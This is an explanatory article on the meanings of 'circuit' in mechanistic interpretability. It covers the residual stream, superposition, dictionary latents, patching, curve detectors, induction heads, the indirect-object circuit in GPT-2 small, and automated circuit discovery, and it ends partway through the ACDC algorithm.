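# What "circuit" means in mechanistic interpretability: cross-layer features, mechanisms and the reporting of model components

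## How a transformer computes, and what a feature is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Researchers usually call a piece of that computation a "circuit", but they use the word loosely. Two papers can report circuits for the same behaviour and mean different kinds of object. One may mean a set of the network's built-in parts whose removal disrupts the behaviour, while the other means a sequence of operations on the properties that the network represents. In *What is a circuit?*, a question posted on an online forum, a reader compared these two meanings and asked whether different definitions of the represented properties would yield different circuits.

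The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes may be architectural parts or represented features. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that researchers often leave the basic causal units of their explanations undefined. Some researchers now prefer the word "mechanism" to "circuit". Distinguishing these uses of "circuit" requires some knowledge of what parts a transformer has and of what it means for a network to represent something.

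### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are numbers that are learned in training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. A claim about weights therefore holds for any input, unlike a claim about activations, which may hold only for the inputs that someone examined.

The transformer is the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. In the standard design each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and neither of them overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and after three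 layers it equals

x₃ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where x₀ is the embedding, a₁ the output of the first attention layer, m₁ the output of the first MLP layer, and so on. A last matrix turns the final total into logits, one score for each possible next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. Because layers only add to the stream, two layers far apart can interact directly. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 writes along the vector (1, 0, 2) and a neuron in layer 9 reads the stream with the weights (3, 1, 0). The dot product is 3, so each unit of activity in the earlier neuron raises the input of the later one by 3. Layers 3 to 8 add their own terms to the stream without changing this one. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later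 layer's input weights gives this number for every pair of neurons in the two layers. Elhage and colleagues call these numbers "virtual weights". Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that varies with the input.

A feature may not belong clearly to one layer, because several layers can add to the same direction in the residual stream. Suppose layer 2 adds 0.6 units along the direction that represents French text, and layer 5 adds another 0.4. The stream carries the full value of 1.0 from layer 5 onwards. Layer 9 reads that value, but the separate contributions can't be recovered from the sum. A later layer may also erase the value. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this erasure in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that they write out the negative of what they read in. They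 suspect that the reason is crowding in the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Crosscoders, which are learned dictionaries that cover several layers at once, are one response to the difficulty of assigning a feature to a layer.

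### Attention heads and MLP layers

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Each head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position it might read from. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, and scales and normalises the results to get weights that sum to one. Finally, it uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions and multiplies the average by an output matrix to produce its output.

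An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues trace a path from tokens through each pair of matrices and call these paths the head's QK circuit and OV circuit, so in their usage a circuit can run through a single head.

They also found that this separation causes errors. In a one-layer model, a head may learn that "mind" is likely after "keep … in" and that "bay" is likely after "keep … at". Whether the head looks back to "keep" from "in" or from "at", it copies the same information, which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". So the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, and they often observed such mistakes.

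An MLP layer acts at each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back. The entries of this wider vector are the neurons. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Barez and colleagues give a rough summary in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

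ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes affect the computation and form what is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but this question mostly doesn't make sense for a single coordinate of the stream.

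### Two senses of "feature"

"Feature" can mean a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", or the thing inside the network that represents the property, usually a direction in activation space. People switch between the two senses without noticing, because a sentence like "the model has a French feature" makes sense with either. A reply to *What is a circuit?* gives the example of the title "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", which makes a claim about how models represent things, not about which things they represent.

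Even the input sense of "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. It could be any property that humans understand, but a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with this last definition in mind, but they granted that it is slightly circular and thought it too early to commit to any of the three.

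The internal sense of "feature" assumes that networks represent properties linearly. On this view, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. They also warn against inferring too much from a direction that changes a model's behavior. If adding a direction to the residual stream makes a model refuse requests, the direction influences refusal, but it may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of that representation.

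### More features than dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". A leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Colour makes a convenient small case, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also illustrates the idea with three colours and two dimensions. Let the features be red, green and blue, and give each a direction of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

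- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

An input is stored as the sum of the directions of the colours present. Taking the dot product of this vector with a colour's direction, then applying ReLU, reads that colour back.

| Colours present | Stored vector | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
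| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, it is recovered perfectly. The −0.5 readings are interference, the trace that one feature leaves on the readings for the others, and ReLU removes them. When two colours are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when three are present, they cancel out and none is recovered.

How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often colours occur together. Suppose each colour appears independently of the others. If each is present in 5% of inputs, only about 0.7% of inputs contain two or more, and the network can represent a third feature with little downside. If each is present in half of inputs, half of inputs contain two or more, and the scheme works poorly. Features that are rarely present are called "sparse".

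Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a learned matrix, Wᵀ its transpose and b a learned offset. With five features and two dimensions, networks trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon. In a pentagon, an active feature adds a positive amount to its neighbours' outputs. ReLU removes only negative values, so the networks learned a slightly negative offset to remove this interference. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

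The equilateral triangle in the example is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the features' vectors onto its direction. Each colour gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. Larger spaces can fit far more features relative to their size, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

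If the two coordinates of the example were neurons, the first would change with every colour, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If a network stores just two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the directions are perpendicular and the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were no more features than neurons, and they call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The toy networks show that superposition can occur, but it is still unclear how much of the polysemanticity in large models it explains.

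### Learned dictionaries and their latents

If features are directions that do not correspond to single neurons, researchers need a method for finding them, such as a sparse autoencoder. This is a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct the activation vector at one place in a model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once.

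Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a dictionary of features, but it uses the input of a component, usually an MLP layer, to predict that component's output. It therefore approximates what the layer computes, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the vector at a single point.

Many researchers also called the dictionary entries "features", which gave the word yet another meaning. A growing number now say "latent". The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as one encoder-decoder pair, meaning the weights that compute how active the entry is and the direction it adds to the sum. A latent is therefore part of the autoencoder, not the data. DeepMind's language model interpretability team adopted the term in its report on Gemma Scope, and *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a post from that team, defends the choice. On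 this argument, whether a particular latent describes a feature well is a separate question, so latents and features need different names.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its dictionary entries stay the same. Enlarging the dictionary may also split a broad entry into several narrow ones. In both cases the network under study stays the same, so its features must too, even when the dictionary entries change.

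Researchers still use these terms differently. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for what the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. *Position* (2025) nearly reverses this, using "feature" for the activation of one autoencoder unit and "concept" for the property of the input. Barez and colleagues also use "concept" for the property, but they use "feature" for the internal structure. The forum reply uses "latent" for internal representations in general. The narrower sense, one unit of a learned dictionary, is more useful because it leaves open whether the unit matches anything the network uses.

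### Ablation and activation patching

A direction or an attention head can be active during a task without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers change its value and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes the value by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value that the same part takes on a different prompt. Mueller and colleagues write the resulting score, the indirect effect, as some measure of the output in the normal run minus the same measure with the replacement in place.

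Suppose that for the prompt "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" exceeds the logit of "Rome" by 5, and one attention head contributes 2 of that difference. Setting the head's output to zero reduces the difference to 3, an effect of 2. Suppose also that the head's output for "The capital of Italy is" favours "Rome" by 2. Patching in that output instead reduces the difference to 1, an effect of 4. The effect doubles only because the replacement differs. A researcher who keeps every head with an effect above 3 would include this one after patching but not after zeroing.

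These interventions work on heads, neurons and directions, but Mueller and colleagues stress a practical difference. The architecture defines the heads and neurons, so researchers can test them directly. Researchers first need another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, to identify directions that run across many neurons, and errors in that tool carry over into the result.

A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. If two heads each supply enough evidence for "Paris", removing either alone may change little, and a researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on such redundant pathways.

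## Circuits as features joined by weights

Researchers working on image classifiers brought the word "circuit" into mechanistic interpretability. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of short articles on InceptionV1, a vision network with around 10,000 neurons, with the aim of studying it neuron by neuron. The first essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network.

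Their glossary defines a node as either a neuron or a direction, where a direction is a linear combination of neurons in one layer. Two nodes share an edge if they are in adjacent layers. If both nodes are neurons, the edge's weight is the network's own weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, the edge's weight is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the weight matrix between the two layers. The glossary uses "feature" in the internal sense, for any scalar function of the input, meaning one number computed from the image. In the essay, the features are directions and "often simply individual neurons".

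Under this definition, a circuit with any edges spans at least two layers. A circuit exists in the weights, regardless of which image the network is processing. The definition doesn't require a circuit to account for any particular output of the classifier or provide a test for whether a circuit is complete. Olah and colleagues say only that the features should be tightly linked and that the circuits they study often contain fewer than a dozen features.

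The term comes mostly from biology, where a neural circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out some function. Olah and colleagues present their approach as inspired by neuroscience and cellular biology. They borrow several of their tests from visual neuroscience, and the term "circuit motif", for a pattern that recurs across circuits, from systems biology. The link with electronics is looser. Olah and colleagues report circuits that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features, as logic gates do over voltages, and in both cases the wiring stays fixed while the signals change. But engineers design electronic circuits from parts with known functions, whereas nobody designed the wiring of InceptionV1, so researchers have to choose which subgraph to isolate and work out what each node does.

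### Reading an algorithm from a curve detector's weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. In the layer mixed3b, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. The layer before it, mixed3a, contains line detectors and cruder curve detectors.

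In one example, the nodes are an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full curve detector in mixed3b with the same orientation. The edge between them is a 5×5 grid of weights. The positive weights form the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the full detector becomes more active when the early detector fires anywhere along the arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The algorithm adds up the evidence along the arc for small curves that bend the right way and subtracts the evidence for curves that bend the wrong way.

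Suppose, for example, that the arc covers five cells of the grid, and in each cell the matching early detector has weight 1 and the opposing one has weight −1.

- A curve that fully excites the matching detector in all five cells gives 5.
- If something hides two of the cells, the same curve gives 3.
- A curve that bends the other way gives −5, which ReLU turns into 0.
- A straight line that excites both early detectors at 0.4 gives 2 − 2 = 0.

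The grids for the other orientations are roughly rotated copies of this one. Olah and colleagues call this symmetry "equivariance," and because of it, someone who understands one of the ten detectors mostly understands the other nine.

The grid is a slight simplification. InceptionV1 first compresses the earlier layer into a few channels and then applies the 5×5 weights to those. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together to get a single grid, ignoring the ReLU between them. They also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

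*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the neurons it calls curve detectors do detect curves, four from what the neurons respond to and three from the circuit. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines the responses at length. When the researchers optimised images to excite these neurons, they got curves every time. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. The labels separated cleanly by activation, though less clearly at low activations. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, which is plausible, since many images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves turned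 out to contain faint ones.

The circuit-based arguments are that the incoming weights implement a sensible algorithm, that the later neurons which read from curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, and that a person can rebuild the detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Their artificial neurons responded much like the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. The rebuilding is the most convincing of the seven arguments, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. It doesn't rule out that the original neurons also do something else through the smaller weights. None of the seven arguments measures how much the classifier's final label depends on these neurons.

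Olah and colleagues also describe a larger circuit, for dog heads, that spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. The evidence for this circuit is weaker, because Olah and colleagues had read the weights but had not yet tested their account by editing them. They also acknowledge that more direct routes to the later neurons bypass both pathways.

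### When a neuron stands for several features

Although the definition allows any direction to be a node, the worked examples mostly use neurons. This works only if each neuron represents one feature, and Olah and colleagues knew that some don't. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

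The weights between such neurons can be misleading. Suppose two neurons both respond to dogs and to cars, with the dog feature along (0.8, −0.6) and the car feature along (0.6, 0.8). A neuron in the next layer reads them with weights 2 and −1.5. A circuit drawn between neurons has two strong edges, and since both earlier neurons respond to cars, it seems that cars affect the later neuron. The glossary's formula for directions gives a different result:

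- dog: 0.8 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−1.5) = 2.5
- car: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = 0

The car feature has no effect on the later neuron. Both drawings have the same weights and differ only in the choice of nodes.

Olah and colleagues found a real case of this kind by following a circuit. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector before mixing it with other features, they concluded that the network benefits from this mixing, which they called superposition.

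Even the set of curve detectors turned out to be incomplete. *Curve Detectors* noted gaps in the orientations that the ten neurons cover, and suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found latents that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double latent grew weaker and the single ones stronger, which suggests that the double latent was an artefact of the first autoencoder. Gorton calls this a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic count. It also covers only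 the nodes of a circuit, because Gorton did not trace the weights between the new latents. Still, a circuit drawn from the original neurons, the most closely studied in the network, would have left out several curve features.

### The QK and OV circuits of an attention head

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues set out to do for transformers what the *Distill* series had done for InceptionV1. They couldn't copy the method directly because they had little success interpreting MLP neurons, and the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates aren't useful units to interpret either. Instead, they studied small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, and described what each attention head does in terms of tokens, whose meaning is already known.

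Let W_E be the embedding matrix, W_U the matrix that produces the logits, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O a head's query, key, value and output matrices. In a one-layer model, the head's two circuits are the matrix products

QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each product is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the attention score between a destination token, where the head gathers information, and a source token earlier in the text. An entry in the OV table is how much a source token raises the logit of a possible next token if the head attends fully to that source token.

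One pattern that Elhage and colleagues found in these tables raises the score of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. A head could do this with very few numbers. Let the stream have three dimensions, with "Israel" embedded as (1, 0, 0) and "K" as (0, 1, 0), and let the head's queries, keys and values be single numbers:

- W_Q = (0, 3, 0), so "K" has query 3.
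- W_K = (1, 0, 0), so "Israel" has key 1 and "K" has key 0.
- W_V = (2, 0, 0), so "Israel" has value 2 and "K" has value 0.
- W_O writes the result along (0, 0, 1), and the row of W_U for "nes" is (0, 0, 2).

If the text contains only these two tokens, the head at "K" computes the following.

| | Source "Israel" | Source "K" |
|---|---|---|
| QK entry, with "K" as destination | 3 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.95 | 0.05 |
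| OV entry for "nes" | 4 | 0 |
| Contribution to the logit of "nes" | 3.8 | 0 |

Softmax converts the scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so "Israel" gets e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95.

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the OV circuits can be read as ordinary tables of weights.

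An OV circuit fits the 2020 definition fairly well. Each entry is a row of W_U times the head's matrices times a column of W_E, a product with the same form as n₁Wn₂ᵀ. Each entry is therefore an edge between two directions, one for the source token and one for the predicted token. A QK circuit fits less well, because each entry relates two input tokens to produce a score that controls how strongly the OV edge acts. Elhage and colleagues call bilinear circuits like this unusual.

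The tables are also enormous. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where one knows what any lookup means but can't hold all of it in mind.

The 2020 glossary supports using "circuit" to mean structure that crosses layers, since its edges connect adjacent layers, but under the 2021 usage a single head in one layer can be a circuit. One later argument for saying "mechanism" instead was that it was unclear whether a single query-key lookup should count as a circuit.

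### The induction circuit, from A B … A to B

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and classify it by which matrix of the later head reads the earlier head's output. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier output changes the later head's queries or keys, and therefore where it attends. In V-composition, the earlier output changes what the later head copies. Two heads joined by V-composition act like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns.

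K-composition produces the best-known circuit in transformers. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A. A sensible guess is that B comes next, because B followed A last time. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and copies the token it finds there into the stream. After the first layer, each position therefore carries its own token and the one before it:

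| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Key matches the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The induction head, in the second layer, computes its query from the current token, which is A at position 4, and its keys from the copied tokens. The only match is at position 2, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then raises the logit of that position's own token, B. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds very little.

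K-composition adds the product W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E to the induction head's QK circuit, where the primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. For induction to work, this matrix needs high entries where the row and column correspond to the same token, so that A in the query matches A in the key. A QK circuit in the second layer can thus run through a head in the first. A one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the shifted keys, so it can copy tokens that seem plausible but can't look up what followed A last time.

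To test this account, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which don't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. They also calculated the eigenvalues of the relevant matrices. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own score, as expected of a matrix that matches or copies tokens. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, but combined with the results on random sequences, they are good evidence for it.

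The two-head circuit is the minimal version. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of how the heads compose, and the corrected circuit for that model is bigger than the one they first drew. The previous-token head still has the same role, but two of the induction heads also read from another head that attends to the last several tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looks for the same thing in larger models. It describes "a circuit consisting of a pair of attention heads in different layers", so the nodes are now heads. The edge between them is still a product of weights and, like other virtual weights, can join non-adjacent layers. The paper uses "induction head" for both the whole circuit and its second head, which can confuse readers.

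Reading the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour instead. They counted any head that, on repeated random tokens, raises the likelihood of B after A B … A. They then tried to show that these heads also have the wiring found in small models. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head when position information is available in the residual stream, so two heads could pass the same behavioural test with different weights. Both would count as induction heads, but under the 2020 definition they would belong to different circuits.

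### What later definitions keep

The 2020 wording has outlasted the practice it described. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) still defines circuits as subgraphs "consisting of features and the weights connecting them". But its examples of progress include a study of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence, where the circuit is made of attention heads. Strictly, the definition covers this circuit only if a head counts as a feature. Barez and colleagues avoid the problem by also allowing architectural parts as nodes. Most authors still share the "subgraph" part of the original definition.

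*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also treats weights as edges. It describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is any nonzero weight between two nodes. One circuit, for a task involving quotation marks, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer writes two signals to the residual stream, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A much later attention layer uses the first signal in its keys, which are part of the QK circuit, and the second in its values, which are part of the OV circuit. Both uses can be traced to individual weights.

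That is close to what Olah and colleagues wanted to do with InceptionV1, but they took the nodes to be features and hoped that neurons would usually match them. In the sparse transformers, the nodes are architectural parts by definition, and the researchers train the network to make those parts easier to interpret. They also select each circuit by pruning the network for a particular task, whereas the curve circuit began with a family of neurons that someone had noticed and wanted to explain.

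## Circuits as the components a behaviour depends on

Most researchers who look for circuits in language models start from a behaviour. They pick a task that the model does well and a metric for its performance. Then they look for a small set of attention heads, MLP layers or connections that keeps performance high when they disable the rest. The circuit's nodes are components, so the search can start before anyone knows which features the model represents.

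The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour, with nodes such as neurons, attention heads and embeddings. They describe this as coarser than the 2020 definition, whose nodes are features.

### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", which can be found by listing the names so far, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, this logit difference averaged 3.56,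 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated, since every original sentence repeats a name. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average value as a constant.

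The choice of average partly determines which behaviour the circuit covers. A head that only signals that some name should come next does so in the three-name sentences too, so the average retains that signal. The circuit therefore covers the choice between Mary and John, and mostly leaves out how the model predicts that a name comes next.

Wang and colleagues also needed to know which heads act on which. Head A can affect the output directly or by changing what a later head B does. Their technique, path patching, separates these two effects. To measure A's direct effect on the logits, they replace A's output with its output on a three-name sentence, hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP layers recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls. To measure A's effect on B's query, they record the query B computes under the same conditions, insert it into a normal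 run, and measure the logit difference again.

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three heads in the late layers directly raised the logit difference. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name through one of these heads' value and output matrices, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name mover heads. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

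Four earlier heads change the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass on two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. To separate the signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × p + 0.99 × t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position matters more than the name.

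The remaining heads supply these signals or stand in for the name movers.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, with the same result |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signals to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers off "John" |
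| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are disabled |

Induction heads were already known to predict the next token in a repeated sequence. Here their output indicates a position, so a head's contribution to a given task can't be inferred from its usual function alone.

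Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They disabled all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

The circuit contains no MLP layers because the researchers left all of them running. Disabling any single MLP layer other than the first does little harm, but when the researchers disabled every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLP layers, and the researchers did not determine what role those layers play.

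### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is disabled. K is a set of heads to remove, and C \ K means C without K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.
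- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit is faithful in this sense if it behaves like the full model when run alone, as measured by its score. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so they put its performance at 87% of the full model's.

Completeness and minimality are needed because models can have redundant pathways. For example, a model might contain two separate pathways, P and Q, and score 4 if either works and 0 if neither does. P alone scores 4, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit. If P is removed from both the circuit and the model, the empty circuit scores 0, but the model still scores 4 because it has Q. This gap of 4 shows that P was incomplete. The circuit containing both P and Q is complete, but removing part of P doesn't change its score while Q still works. The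 minimality test therefore allows other heads to be removed first. Once Q is gone, removing a necessary part of P lowers the score from 4 to 0.

The real circuit has too many subsets to test them all. It did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to maximise the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the strictest test of completeness.

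The circuit passes the minimality test, but some heads pass only narrowly. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 0.24. Putting the most important one back raises this to 1.01, a difference of about 22% of the model's score. For the weakest backup heads, the difference is 0.04, or about 1%.

Faithfulness alone does not establish that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, although a greedy search found equally large gaps between each circuit and the model.

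If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, whereas an extra sentence about John left the error rate at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. The result is still useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how they disabled the heads.

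### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that studies like this one follow the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching, which is slow by hand.

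ACDC works on edges. The residual stream links each component to every later one, which gives about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Cutting an edge means that the later component receives the earlier one's output from a corrupted prompt, one in which the behaviour is absent. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, cut one incoming edge.
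3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the next edge.

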